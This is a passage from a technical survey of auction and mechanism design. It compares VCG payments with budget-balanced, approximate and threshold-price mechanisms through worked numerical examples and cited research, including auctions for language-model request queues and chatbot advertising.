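Krishna and Perry show that if the generalised VCG mechanism collects at least zero on average, a designer can start from this balanced mechanism and add fixed transfers between participants so that everyone is willing to join. So an efficient, balanced and voluntary mechanism exists exactly when VCG does not run an average deficit. The departments meet this condition, because VCG collects 1/3 from them on average, but the buyer and seller do not.

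### Giving up the least valuable trade

Markets with many buyers and sellers can avoid a deficit at a much lower cost in efficiency. McAfee (1992), in *A dominant strategy double auction*, designed a mechanism that is truthful in dominant strategies and gives up at most one trade, the least valuable one. Suppose four buyers each want one unit and four sellers each have one:

| Rank | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Gain if they trade |
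|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | None |

In the efficient outcome, the first three pairs trade, for a total gain of 13. VCG would charge each of the three buyers 4 and pay each of the three sellers 5, leaving a deficit of 3.

McAfee's mechanism first tries a single price halfway between the fourth buyer's value and the fourth seller's cost, which is 3.5 here. The third seller has a cost of 4 and would refuse that price, so the mechanism cancels the third trade. The two remaining buyers each pay the cancelled buyer's value of 5, and the two remaining sellers each receive the cancelled seller's cost of 4. The gain is 12 instead of 13, and the operator keeps 2. These prices are the reverse of those under VCG, where buyers paid 4 and sellers received 5.

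If the fourth buyer's value were 3 instead of 1, the trial price would be 4.5. All three pairs would accept it, so the mechanism would be efficient and its budget would balance exactly. In both cases a trader can change its own price only by dropping out of the trade, so honest reporting is best.

With one buyer and one seller, the only trade is also the least valuable, so the mechanism never allows it. McAfee found that the inefficiency shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of traders $n$ grows. Gresik and Satterthwaite, in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, had already found that the inefficiency of the best possible mechanisms that are truthful on average also falls as traders join.

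The operator's profit can be a problem in itself. Suppose there are only two buyers, who each value the good at 10, and two sellers with no costs. McAfee's mechanism allows one trade, charges the buyer 10 and pays the seller nothing, so the operator keeps the whole gain from that trade. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016), in *SBBA*, point out that the money left over can be almost all the gain from trade, and propose a variant in which the traders' payments balance exactly. Loertscher and Mezzetti (2019), in *A Dominant Strategy, Double Clock Auction with Estimation-Based Tâtonnement*, develop a deficit-free auction for traders who each buy or sell several units.

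### Balancing with an unpredictable payment rule

A recent proposal keeps the efficient allocation and returns all of VCG's surplus, but it relies on an unusual assumption about how people deal with uncertainty. Odahara (2026), in *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, considers a second-price auction with bids of 9, 6 and 1, where the first bidder wins and pays 6. The organiser commits in advance to two payment rules and applies one of them after the bids are in:

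| | Second-price auction | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 (bids 9) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Bidder 2 (bids 6) | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Bidder 3 (bids 1) | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Payments sum to zero under both rules. An event unrelated to the bids decides which rule applies, and nobody knows the odds. Odahara assumes that each bidder judges the auction by their own worst case. Bidder 1 therefore plans on paying 6, as under Rule A, and the other two plan on receiving nothing, as under Rule B. These are the same payments as in the second-price auction, so honest bidding remains optimal.

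The incentives break down if bidders think in terms of probabilities. Suppose bidder 2 thinks there is any chance of Rule A, and its rivals bid 9 and 1. Raising its losing bid from 6 to 8 would increase the winner's payment to 8 and its own refund under Rule A from 3 to 4, at no cost to itself. Odahara also proves that if everyone knows the exact odds, this kind of repair works only for payments that already balance.

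The scheme is more expensive when the odds are only partly known. In a version with three rules, each guaranteed to apply at least 4/15 of the time, one rule would make the winner pay 14 for an item it values at 9. In its main form, the mechanism also cannot cover a deficit, so it doesn't help the buyer and seller.

Odahara compares it with the Bailey and Cavallo refunds described earlier. For the same three bids, their mechanism collects 6, refunds 8/3 and leaves the organiser with 10/3. Their mechanism works for ordinary bidders, so Odahara recommends it wherever the organiser is allowed to keep some money.

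### Reserve prices and extra bidders

By Krishna and Perry's theorem, no efficient auction earns more revenue on average than VCG, so a seller who wants more must give up some efficiency. In the earlier example with two uniform bidders, a reserve price of 1/2 raised average revenue from 1/3 to 5/12 but lowered welfare by 1/12.

The seller could instead look for another bidder. With three bidders and no reserve, the average second-highest value is 1/2, which is more than 5/12, and the item still goes to whoever values it most. Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions versus Negotiations*, showed that this is a general result. Under reasonable assumptions, including independent information, an auction with no reserve price earns more than the best possible selling procedure with one bidder fewer. For bidders with uniform values, the average revenues are:

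| Bidders | No reserve | Reserve of 1/2 | No reserve, one more bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.531 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.833 |

With an extra bidder, the seller could run the revenue-maximizing procedure on the original bidders and, if the item stays unsold, give it to the extra bidder for free. This earns the same revenue as before and always allocates the item. Among procedures that always allocate the item, the second-price auction earns the most when the bidders are alike, under a mild condition on their values that the uniform distribution meets. So the second-price auction with the extra bidder earns at least as much as the revenue-maximizing procedure without that bidder.

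The extra bidder must be comparable to the others, because one who values the item at almost nothing adds almost no revenue. As the number of comparable bidders grows, the revenue added by a reserve price shrinks quickly, and in the table it is below 0.0001 with ten bidders.

Efficiency and revenue can still conflict when taking part is costly. *Why Do Sellers (Usually) Prefer Auctions?* (Bulow and Klemperer, 2009) compares an auction for a company with a process in which potential buyers decide one after another whether to enter. The sequential process is always more efficient, but early buyers can make high bids that deter later ones, which moves profit from the seller to the buyers. The auction usually earns more because it attracts more entrants.

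### One price for every unit

VCG revenue also serves as a yardstick for simpler mechanisms that do not ask for truthful reports. Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, study the sale of a divisible resource such as network capacity. A bidder's value may rise at a decreasing rate as its share grows, so under VCG it would have to report a whole curve. In their mechanism it reports one number, $\theta_i$, and receives a share proportional to $\theta_i^{1/\alpha}$, where the seller picks $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Everyone pays the same price per unit,

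$$\lambda = \Big(\sum_i \theta_i^{1/\alpha}\Big)^{\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, this is the Kelly mechanism, in which each bidder pays its report. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the mechanism approaches a first-price auction.

In equilibrium, it earns at least $1/(1+\alpha)$ of VCG revenue if each bidder has a constant value per unit. The same bound holds for any two bidders whose values rise at a decreasing rate. If $n$ bidders all have the same such values, the fraction is at least $(n-1)/(n-1+\alpha)$. Welfare is at least

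$$\frac{1 + 2\sqrt{\alpha}}{(1+\sqrt{\alpha})^2}$$

of the highest possible, which is 3/4 at $\alpha = 1$ and 8/9 at $\alpha = 1/4$.

For example, suppose two bidders value the whole resource at 10 and 8, and value any share of it proportionally. VCG gives everything to the first bidder and earns 8. The mechanism earns about 4.4 with welfare 9.1 when $\alpha = 1$, and about 7.0 with welfare 9.3 when $\alpha = 1/4$. When values per unit are constant, it never earns more than VCG, because the second-highest bidder always buys a share, so the price cannot exceed that bidder's value. The seller gives up some revenue and efficiency in return for short reports and one price for everyone.

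### When a losing bidder offered more

In the small knapsack auction, A and B win and pay 4 and 3, so the seller collects 7. C bid 9 for the same capacity and lost. C and the seller would both be better off if C took the whole capacity for 8.

Economists call a set of payments a core outcome if no group of the seller and some bidders could make a deal that all its members prefer. Here A and B must together pay at least 9 to rule out a deal between the seller and C, and neither may pay more than its value, which is 6 for A and 5 for B. Many pairs of payments meet these conditions, such as 6 from A and 3 from B, or 4 from A and 5 from B.

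The VCG-nearest rule takes the core payments with the lowest total and picks the pair closest to the VCG payments. The VCG payments of 4 and 3 total 7, which is 2 less than the lowest core total of 9, so the rule adds 1 to each, and A pays 5 and B pays 4.

Governments have used this kind of rule in the combinatorial clock auction, a format for selling spectrum licences in packages. *Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2025) reports that these auctions raised over 20 billion dollars between 2012 and 2014. Bidders respond to rising prices over several rounds, then bid on additional packages. The paper notes that the auction's VCG-nearest payments are not truthful, though the economist Peter Cramton has argued that they give good incentives in practice.

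The rule serves the efficient set of bidders and charges losers nothing, so by the uniqueness theorem it could be truthful only if A paid 4 and B paid 3. A instead pays 5, though it would win with any report above 4, so it has a reason to report less. If A reports $a$ and B reports honestly, A pays $(a + 4)/2$, so lowering its report by one unit saves it half a unit. If A reports 4, it still wins (provided the seller breaks the tie in its favour) and pays 4. B's payment rises to 5 because B now covers A's share of the extra cost.

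B can reason the same way and report 3. If both do so, their reports total 7, C wins with 9, and welfare falls from 11 to 9. The same problem affects every efficient rule that charges losers nothing and always picks core payments, because VCG payments are sometimes outside the core.

The seller also cannot count on the extra revenue. If the bidders' values are independent and could be as low as 0, Krishna and Perry's theorem applies to the equilibrium of any auction, including one with VCG-nearest payments, so either bidders lower their reports until the seller earns no more on average than under VCG, or the auction sometimes serves the wrong bidders.

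Adding a bidder can also lower VCG revenue. Suppose A, B and C each have a value of 9, and C needs twice as much capacity as A or B. With only A and C present, one of them wins and pays 9. When B joins, A and B win together. Removing either one would not increase the others' total value, so both pay nothing and revenue falls from 9 to 0. Bulow and Klemperer's result does not cover this case because the bidders are not competing for a single item.

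## Using the VCG payment formula with a non-optimal allocation

The VCG mechanism requires the seller to find the efficient allocation exactly. With 100 bidders, there are about $10^{30}$ groups to consider. If the seller instead uses an algorithm that quickly finds a good allocation and puts its answer into the VCG payment formula, the resulting mechanism is usually not truthful.

### Why the best allocation can be out of reach

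The knapsack problem is NP-hard. A fast method for solving every case, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

Good approximate answers to the knapsack problem are easier to find. According to Dobzinski and Nisan's *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions* (2014), fast algorithms can come as close to the best total as the seller likes. Other allocation problems are harder even to approximate. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham's *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* considers bidders who each want one particular set of goods. With $k$ goods, under a conjecture similar to P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than $1/\sqrt{k}$ of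 the highest welfare, or about a tenth for 100 goods.

The United States government faced such a problem when it bought back television frequencies in an auction that ended in 2017. *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (Milgrom and Segal, 2020) reports that the stations staying on air had to fit into fewer channels under more than a million constraints, most of which kept nearby stations from interfering with each other. Even checking whether a group of stations fits is NP-hard. Tests by the Federal Communications Commission showed that no one could find the most valuable group exactly in a reasonable time.

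VCG also requires one more optimisation for each winner, so if 100 bidders win, the seller must solve 101 problems. Shortcuts exist in special cases. Wilkens and Sivan note that when a buyer purchases the cheapest route through a network whose links run both ways, finding all the VCG prices takes about as long as finding the route. The television problem had no such shortcut, and computing the VCG outcome for a scaled-down version took more than 90 days of processor time on average.

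### A greedy rule with VCG payments

Without B, the small knapsack auction has two bidders. A has size 1 and value 6, C has size 2 and value 9, and the seller has a capacity of 2. A common greedy rule ranks bidders by value per unit of size and serves each in turn if there is still room. A is worth 6 per unit and C is worth 4.5, so the rule serves A first, which leaves too little room for C. Welfare is 6, although serving C instead would give 9.

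C would get 9 without A and gets nothing when A is served, so the VCG formula charges A $9 - 0 = 9$ for something worth 6 to it, and A loses 3. If A reports 4 instead, the rule ranks C first and A pays $9 - 9 = 0$. A does better by bidding low, and its lie also raises welfare from 6 to 9.

Lehmann and colleagues give a similar example with two goods. Red bids 10 for the first good, Blue bids 8 for the second, and Green bids 19 for both. The rule ranks bidders by bid per good, so it serves Red and Blue for a total of 18. It charges Red $19 - 8 = 11$, which is more than Red bid, so Red would do better to bid 9 and lose.

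The formula can also set prices too low. If B, with size 1 and value 5, joins A and C, the greedy rule serves A and B, which is the efficient choice. To price A, the seller runs the rule again without A. The rule then serves B first, which leaves no room for C, so the total value is 5 instead of the optimal 9. A therefore pays $5 - 5 = 0$. B also pays nothing, so the seller collects 0 instead of the 7 under VCG.

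Lies that each improve the outcome alone can make it worse together. With only A and C present, A pays C's report if A wins, so A wants to win only when its value is higher than C's report. But the greedy rule serves A whenever A's report is more than half of C's. If A reports half its value, it wins exactly when its value is higher than C's report. For the same reason, C does best by reporting double its value.

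Suppose A's value is 6 and C's is 4. If both report honestly, the rule serves A, which is efficient. But if they adjust their reports, to 3 for A and 8 for C, the rule ranks C first, at 4 per unit, and welfare falls to 4.

### How much a bidder can gain by lying

Nisan and Ronen call a mechanism VCG-based if it uses the VCG payment formula with an allocation algorithm that may not be optimal. In such a mechanism, a bidder's utility is the total value of the chosen allocation, calculated from the bidder's true value and the others' reports, minus a term $h_i$ that the bidder cannot affect. Lying therefore benefits a bidder only if it leads the algorithm to an allocation with a higher total value.

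This limits how much a lie can gain. Let $W^*$ be the highest possible total and $W_{\text{alg}}$ the total the algorithm reaches when the bidder is honest. An honest bidder's utility is $W_{\text{alg}} - h_i$. A lie leads to some other feasible allocation, whose total cannot exceed $W^*$, so the bidder's utility is then at most $W^* - h_i$. Subtracting gives

$$\text{gain from lying} \;\le\; W^* - W_{\text{alg}}.$$

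In the example with A and C, the limit is $9 - 6 = 3$, which is exactly what A gains by bidding low.

If the algorithm has an approximation guarantee of $\alpha$, a bidder can gain at most $(1 - \alpha)W^*$ by lying. *Approximately-strategyproof and tractable multi-unit auctions* (Kothari, Parkes and Suri, 2005) applies this approach to selling identical units of a good. Its algorithm reaches at least $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the highest welfare, so no bidder can gain more than $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the highest welfare by lying. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 1%.

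But this is 1% of the winners' total value, which in a large auction can be many times a single bidder's value.

Errors in the payments grow with the size of the auction in the same way, because a VCG payment is a small difference between two large totals. In Milgrom and Segal's example of 2,000 television stations, the total is 2,000 times the average station's value, so a 1% error in computing one of the two totals shifts the price by 20 times that value. If the average station were worth 5 million dollars, a single price could be wrong by 100 million dollars. Milgrom and Segal considered this far too much for a practical auction.

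### Optimising over a fixed set

Some approximate allocation rules are still truthful with VCG payments. Maximal-in-range rules, for example, always find the best allocation within a fixed subset of the feasible ones. The seller must choose this subset without looking at the reported values.

The earlier proof that honest reporting is best under VCG still applies, because it requires only that the seller choose the allocation with the highest total reported value from a fixed set, which need not contain every feasible allocation.

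For example, the seller in the small knapsack auction could commit to serving only one bidder. When A, B and C are all present, it serves C for a welfare of 9 instead of the optimal 11, and C pays 6, the highest value among the others. Every bidder does best by bidding truthfully. With $n$ bidders, this rule reaches at least $1/n$ of the highest welfare. But if C is absent, the seller serves only A, even though there is room for B too.

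#### No other VCG-based rules are truthful

Nisan and Ronen proved that this kind of waste is unavoidable in combinatorial auctions, where bidders may value each package of items separately. Any truthful VCG-based mechanism for these auctions must reach the same welfare as some rule that is maximal in range.

The proof assumes that for one set of reports the algorithm fails to choose a better allocation $y$, which it does choose for another set. The proof starts from the second set and changes the reports one bidder at a time, in two rounds. The first round raises each bidder's value for its share of $y$ to an enormous number. The algorithm must keep choosing $y$, or the bidder whose report just changed could gain by returning to its old one. The second round changes the rest of each bidder's report to match the first set. Since $y$ stays the best allocation in the range throughout, truthfulness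 again forces the algorithm to choose it, which contradicts the assumption.

Nisan and Ronen call an auction "reasonable" if an item that only one bidder wants always goes to that bidder. They proved that a truthful VCG-based combinatorial auction is reasonable only if it is fully efficient. If a rule never chooses a certain allocation, and each bidder wants exactly its share of that allocation, then some bidder misses out on an item that nobody else wants. Therefore, unless P = NP, every fast truthful VCG-based combinatorial auction sometimes fails to give an item to the only bidder who wants it.

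The result is worse when a buyer wants to minimise cost. For a wide class of such problems, Nisan and Ronen proved that a truthful VCG-based mechanism is either optimal or can be arbitrarily far from optimal. Suppose two contractors have costs of 3 and 5, and the algorithm mistakenly hires the second. If reporting a cost of 500 would make the algorithm switch to the first contractor, the second could gain 2 by doing so, because VCG payments reward it for lowering the total cost from 5 to 3. For the mechanism to be truthful, the algorithm must therefore still hire the second contractor when its cost really is 500.

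These theorems apply only to VCG payments. For single-value bidders, the greedy rule above is monotone, so the seller can make it truthful by charging threshold prices instead.

#### How close a fixed set can come

Dobzinski and Nisan were more hopeful about rules that are maximal in range. For the knapsack problem, and for bidders that would accept several different quantities, they found a fixed set of allocations whose best member comes within any chosen distance of the highest welfare.

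The seller picks a small number $t$. In each allocation in the set, up to $t$ bidders can receive any amount, and the others receive the remaining capacity in equal blocks. With $n$ bidders there are at most $(n-t)^2$ blocks, so the seller can quickly find the best way to assign them. The seller does this for every choice of the $t$ bidders and keeps the best result.

To see how much welfare this loses, start from the efficient allocation and leave the $t$ most valuable winners as they are. Among the rest, remove the winner that takes up the most capacity. This frees enough room to round everyone else's share up to whole blocks. For example, if five winners share 100 units in 25 blocks of 4, the largest has at least 20 units, while rounding up the other four takes fewer than 16. The removed winner is worth no more than any of the $t$ winners left alone, so it accounts for at most $1/(t+1)$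 of the total. The rule therefore reaches at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{t+1}$$

of the highest welfare.

A stronger welfare guarantee takes much more computing. With 100 bidders, guaranteeing 75% of the highest welfare means trying about 160,000 groups of three, and guaranteeing 90% means trying nearly two trillion groups of nine.

Dobzinski and Nisan also proved that, unless P = NP, no fast rule that is maximal in range can guarantee more than $1 - 1/n$ of the optimal value. If the set contained every way of filling the knapsack, optimising over it would solve the original NP-hard problem. So in some cases the set must leave out a group of bidders that fits and has no room for anyone else. If each bidder in that group has a value of 1 and everyone else 0, every allocation in the set leaves out at least one bidder with a value of 1. For 100 bidders the bound still allows a guarantee of 99%, but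 it rules out algorithms that can approach 100% with a moderate increase in computing time.

Lotteries can get around this limit. The seller fixes a set of lotteries over allocations in advance and always picks the one with the highest expected welfare. With VCG payments, honest reporting is then each bidder's best choice on average over the lottery's outcomes. *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2009) uses randomisation to sell identical units with welfare as close to the optimum as the seller likes, in moderate computing time. Wilkens and Sivan found a way to charge VCG prices that are correct on average after running such a rule only once. Their method sometimes alters the reports at random before running the rule, and some of the payments can be very large.

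#### A queue with restricted orders

Using a restricted set of allocations can have practical advantages besides speed. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) presents an auction for deciding which requests a busy language model should process first. Requests that begin with the same text take less computation when processed one after another, because the computer can reuse its work. The auction therefore considers only orders that keep such requests together, and serves groups with a higher average bid first.

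Each request yields a fraction of its full value equal to the share of the queue behind it, so the first request yields its full value and the last yields nothing. The reverse of an allowed order is also allowed, and each request's shares in the two orders add up to 1. The two orders together therefore yield the sum of all the requests' full values, which is at least the welfare of any order. One of the two must yield at least half of that sum, so restricting the seller to allowed orders loses at most half of the highest possible welfare.

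In experiments, the auction achieved about 80% of the welfare produced by serving requests strictly from the highest bid to the lowest. That unrestricted order increased average delays by up to twelve times.

Harris and colleagues found that if the seller removed a user's requests to calculate what the others could get without that user, the set of allowed orders would change and the seller would have to pay some users. The seller instead sets the user's bids to zero and leaves the requests in the queue. *Boost+* (2026), a mechanism for choosing the transactions in a blockchain block, has a similar requirement. Its algorithm may consider only some of the feasible blocks, but which ones it considers cannot depend on the bids.

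### The second-chance mechanism

Nisan and Ronen proposed another approach, the second-chance mechanism, which keeps whatever algorithm the seller has and lets bidders improve its answer without misreporting their values.

1. The seller publishes its algorithm and a time limit.
2. Each bidder reports its value and may also submit an appeal, which is a small program that takes everyone's reports and suggests different inputs for the algorithm.
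3. The seller runs the algorithm on the original reports and on the inputs each appeal suggests.
4. The seller judges all the resulting allocations by the original reports, picks the one with the highest total, and charges payments by the VCG formula.

In the example with A and C, A can report its true value of 6 and submit an appeal that sets its own report to 0. The algorithm then produces two allocations, A alone for 6 and C alone for 9. The seller picks the second, and A pays nothing. If C's value were 5, the same appeal would not hurt A. The seller would compare 6 with 5 and serve A at a price of 5. A would gain 1, which it would have missed if it had reported 0 instead.

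An honest bidder can still lose money if the algorithm finds a better allocation without that bidder than with it. To prevent this, Nisan and Ronen have the algorithm also try setting each bidder's report to zero in turn and keep the best allocation it finds.

Bidders in this mechanism do not have a dominant strategy in the usual sense. Nisan and Ronen argue that bidders still have reason to be honest because they, like sellers, have limited computing power. They call an action "feasibly dominant" if the bidder knows of no situation in which another action would be better for it. If a bidder knows only which lies exploit the seller's algorithm, and can compute each lie within the time limit, it can report its true value and include those lies in its appeal. The seller will use a lie only when it leads to a better allocation.

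The argument weakens if a bidder can predict the others' appeals, because that bidder might find a false report that makes those appeals work better. Nisan and Ronen did not know whether bidders would have such knowledge in practice. Bidders would also need tools for writing appeals, and the seller would have to set a time limit long enough for the appeals to be useful. No one had tested the mechanism when they published it in 2007.

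Sanghvi and Parkes (2004), in *Hard-to-Manipulate VCG-Based Auctions*, require only that finding a useful lie be NP-hard. Nisan and Ronen objected to this kind of protection because NP-hardness is a worst-case property, so a useful lie may still be easy to find in a typical auction.

### Accepting approximate truthfulness

Some recent designs use the VCG formula with an approximate algorithm, which leaves bidders with a limited incentive to lie. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies advertisers who pay to influence a chatbot's answers. A food court's chatbot, for example, might recommend one restaurant more or less strongly. The platform chooses how much influence each advertiser gets, but it can only estimate the resulting welfare by generating and scoring many sample answers.

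If the chosen allocation is within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected welfare, no advertiser can gain more than $\varepsilon$ on average by lying. An honest advertiser may lose money, but no more than $\varepsilon$ on average, and with $n$ advertisers the platform may have to contribute as much as $n\varepsilon$ of its own money. The platform cannot know $\varepsilon$ exactly, because it does not know the best possible welfare.

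Computing each advertiser's payment also requires a search for the best choice without that advertiser. Liu and colleagues reuse what the platform learned in its main search, which cut the extra computing for payments by more than 99% in their experiments.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads*, apply the same idea to bidders with one private value. Several advertisers share a single computer-generated image. Each has a public description of what it wants to see and a private value for how closely the image matches that description. The bids steer an image generator, which produces several candidates, and the seller picks the one with the highest welfare. To set an advertiser's price, the seller runs the process again without that advertiser.

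The mechanism is not exactly truthful, because the bids affect which images the generator produces. In experiments, the incentive to lie shrank as the number of candidates grew. If the seller generated the candidates without using the bids and then picked the best one, the mechanism would be maximal in range and exactly truthful, but it would probably need many more candidates to find one that suited the highest bidders.

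## Truthful payments for approximate allocations, compared with VCG prices

A seller that uses a fast but imperfect allocation rule can still make honest reporting best for every bidder if the rule is monotone. It does this by charging each winner the threshold price under that rule instead of the price from the VCG formula.

In the auction with only A, who has value 6, and C, who has value 9 and is twice A's size, the greedy rule serves A whenever A reports more than 4.5. A therefore pays 4.5 and gains 1.5 by reporting honestly, whereas the VCG formula charged A 9. C would have to report more than 12 to win, and would then pay 12 for something it values at 9.

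The allocation is still inefficient, and A pays only half of the loss it causes C. A threshold price gives bidders an incentive to bid truthfully whether or not it equals their externality.

### How far a threshold price can be from the VCG price

Suppose a rule uses no lotteries, is truthful, charges losers nothing and always reaches at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the highest welfare. As before, let $W_0$ be the highest total value the other bidders can reach if a given bidder loses, and $W_1$ the highest they can reach if it wins. When the bidder reports $v$, welfare is at most $v + W_1$ if it wins and at most $W_0$ if it loses.

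If $v + W_1$ is less than $\alpha W_0$, serving the bidder would break the guarantee, so it must lose. If $W_0$ is less than $\alpha(v + W_1)$, leaving it out would break the guarantee, so it must win. The threshold price $\theta$ therefore lies in the band

$$\max(\alpha W_0 - W_1,\; 0) \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{W_0}{\alpha} - W_1.$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, both ends equal the VCG price $W_0 - W_1$. This gives a second proof that an efficient, truthful auction in which losers pay nothing must charge VCG prices.

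A rule can reach both ends of the band. Suppose a seller gives an item to bidder 1 if its report is at least 80% of bidder 2's, and to bidder 2 otherwise. This rule's guarantee is 0.8. If bidder 2 reports 10, bidder 1 pays 8 if it wins, which is the lower end. If bidder 1 reports 10, bidder 2 pays 12.5 if it wins, which is the upper end. The VCG price is 10 in both cases.

The band widens as the others' total value grows, so in a large auction even a good guarantee only loosely limits any single price. Suppose 101 bidders each report 1 and the seller has room for 100. For any winner, $W_0$ is 100, $W_1$ is 99 and the VCG price is 1. With a guarantee of 99%, the threshold can be anything from 0 to about 2. Keeping it between 0.99 and 1.01 requires a guarantee of 99.99%. Errors from applying the VCG formula to an approximate allocation grow with the size of the auction in the same way, but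 they also give bidders a reason to lie, whereas threshold prices are truthful wherever they fall in the band.

The band does not apply to lotteries. If a seller flips a coin to choose which of two bidders gets an item, average welfare is at least half of the highest possible, and neither bidder has to pay anything. If the rival reported 10, the band for a guarantee of 1/2 would have required a price between 5 and 20.

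*Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) proves the same bounds for bidders who may assign a separate value to each package of goods. In the two-bidder version, $W_0$ is the second bidder's value for all the goods, and $W_1$ is its value for the goods left after the first bidder buys a package $S$. The price of $S$ minus the price of getting nothing must lie between $\alpha W_0 - W_1$ and $W_0/\alpha - W_1$.

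In a truthful mechanism, the price a bidder faces for $S$ cannot depend on its own report, so every possible first bidder faces the same price. It is enough to bound that price for a first bidder that wants only $S$. If its value is just above the upper bound, the guarantee requires the mechanism to give it $S$, so the price cannot exceed the upper bound. If its value is just below the lower bound, the mechanism must refuse it $S$, so the price cannot be below the lower bound, or the bidder would gain by exaggerating its value. The proof therefore requires that the possible bidders include ones that want a single package. Ron and colleagues note that payments approach VCG payments as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and that the argument extends to more bidders.

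### A greedy auction for sets of goods

Lehmann and colleagues designed threshold payments for bidders who each want one particular set of goods. The seller ranks the bids and accepts each one in turn unless it overlaps with a bid already accepted. The ranking determines how close welfare is guaranteed to come to the optimum. With 100 goods, if the seller ranks by bid per good, a bid of 1.01 for one good ranks above a bid of 100 for all of them, and welfare can be about 1% of the optimum. Ranking by total bid can do equally badly, because one bid of 1.01 for all the goods would block 100 bids of 1 for separate goods.

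Dividing each bid by the square root of the number of goods it requests avoids both problems. With $k$ goods for sale, this ranking guarantees $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the highest welfare, which matches the limit for fast algorithms mentioned earlier.

The guarantee follows from matching each bidder in the efficient allocation with the greedy winner that blocked it, or with itself if it wins in both. If a greedy winner bid $a$ for $s$ goods, at most $s$ bidders are matched with it, because their sets do not overlap and each contains at least one of those $s$ goods. None of these bidders ranks above the winner, so one that wants $t$ goods bid at most $(a/\sqrt{s})\sqrt{t}$. Their sets contain at most $k$ goods in total, so their $\sqrt{t}$ terms sum to at most $\sqrt{sk}$, the value reached when $s$ sets of equal size cover all the goods. Their bids therefore add up to at most $a\sqrt{k}$.

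To price a winner, the seller looks down the ranking for the first bidder that lost only because of that winner. The winner pays the amount that would have tied the two in the ranking, or nothing if there is no such bidder. Lehmann and colleagues compare the resulting revenue with that of VCG in several small auctions of two goods, a and b, using the ranking by bid per good:

| Bids | Greedy auction | VCG |
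|---|---|---|
| 10 for a, 8 for b, 19 for both | Bids of 10 and 8 win and pay 9.5 and 0 | Bid of 19 wins and pays 18 |
| 10 for a, 19 for both | Bid of 10 wins and pays 9.5 | Bid of 19 wins and pays 10 |
| 20 for a, 18 for b, 37 for both | Bids of 20 and 18 win and pay 18.5 and 0 | Bids of 20 and 18 win and pay 19 and 17 |
| 9 for a, 1 for b, 20 for both | Bid of 20 wins and pays 18 | Bid of 20 wins and pays 10 |

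In the last two auctions, both mechanisms choose the same winners, but the greedy auction earns about half as much as VCG in one and almost twice as much in the other. In the last auction, the winner gets two goods and has to beat a bid of 9 per good, so it pays 18, although the other bidders value the two goods at only 10 in total.

These payments remain truthful even if the seller does not know which set each bidder wants. A bidder cannot lower its price by asking for extra goods, and if it leaves out a good it wants, any set it wins is worth nothing to it.

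Lehmann and colleagues proved, however, that no payments make the greedy rule truthful for a bidder with a different value for each of two sets. Suppose Red bids 10 for a, while Green would take either b alone or both goods. If Green values b at 9 and the pair at 21, it offers 10.5 per good for the pair, more than Red's 10, so the rule gives it both. Green will report these values honestly only if the pair costs at most 12 more than b. If Green values b at 1 and the pair at 19, it offers only 9.5 per good for the pair, so the rule gives a to Red and b to Green. To keep Green from exaggerating, the pair must cost at least 18 more than b. Neither price can depend on Green's report, so no payments meet both conditions.

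### Knapsack rules that guarantee half the optimum

In a knapsack auction, ranking bidders by value per unit of size does not by itself guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimal value. With a capacity of 100, a bidder of size 1 and value 2 would keep out a bidder of size 100 and value 100. Akbarpour and colleagues describe a standard correction, which they call SmartGreedy. The seller selects bidders in order of value per unit of size, stopping at the first one that does not fit, and then serves either this group or the single most valuable bidder, whichever is worth more.

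SmartGreedy always reaches at least half of the highest possible welfare. If the seller could serve fractions of bidders, it would do best by filling the capacity in the greedy order, ending with part of the first bidder that did not fit. The highest welfare therefore cannot exceed the greedy group's value plus that bidder's value, and that bidder's value is at most the highest single bidder's value. SmartGreedy chooses the larger of the greedy group's value and the highest single bidder's value, which is at least half of their sum.

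The rule is also monotone, because a winning bidder who raises its report still wins. If the bidder won as part of the greedy group, the higher report leaves the group unchanged and raises the group's total, so the only single bidder who could now overtake the group is that same bidder. If the bidder won alone, it remains the most valuable bidder, and the greedy group's total can rise only if the group now includes it.

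Akbarpour and colleagues give an example with a capacity of 10:

| Bidder | Size | Value | Value per unit of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |

The greedy group contains bidders 1 and 2, worth 3 together, and stops at bidder 3. SmartGreedy therefore serves bidder 3 alone for a welfare of 8, although serving it with bidder 1 would yield 10. Bidder 3 wins as long as its report exceeds 3, so it pays 3. Its VCG price is 1, because the others get $W_0 = 3$ without bidder 3 and $W_1 = 2$ with it, when bidder 1 can still be served. With a guarantee of 1/2, the lower end of the band is $1.5 - 2$, which is negative and so becomes 0, and the upper end is $6 - 2 = 4$. The price of 3 is within this band.

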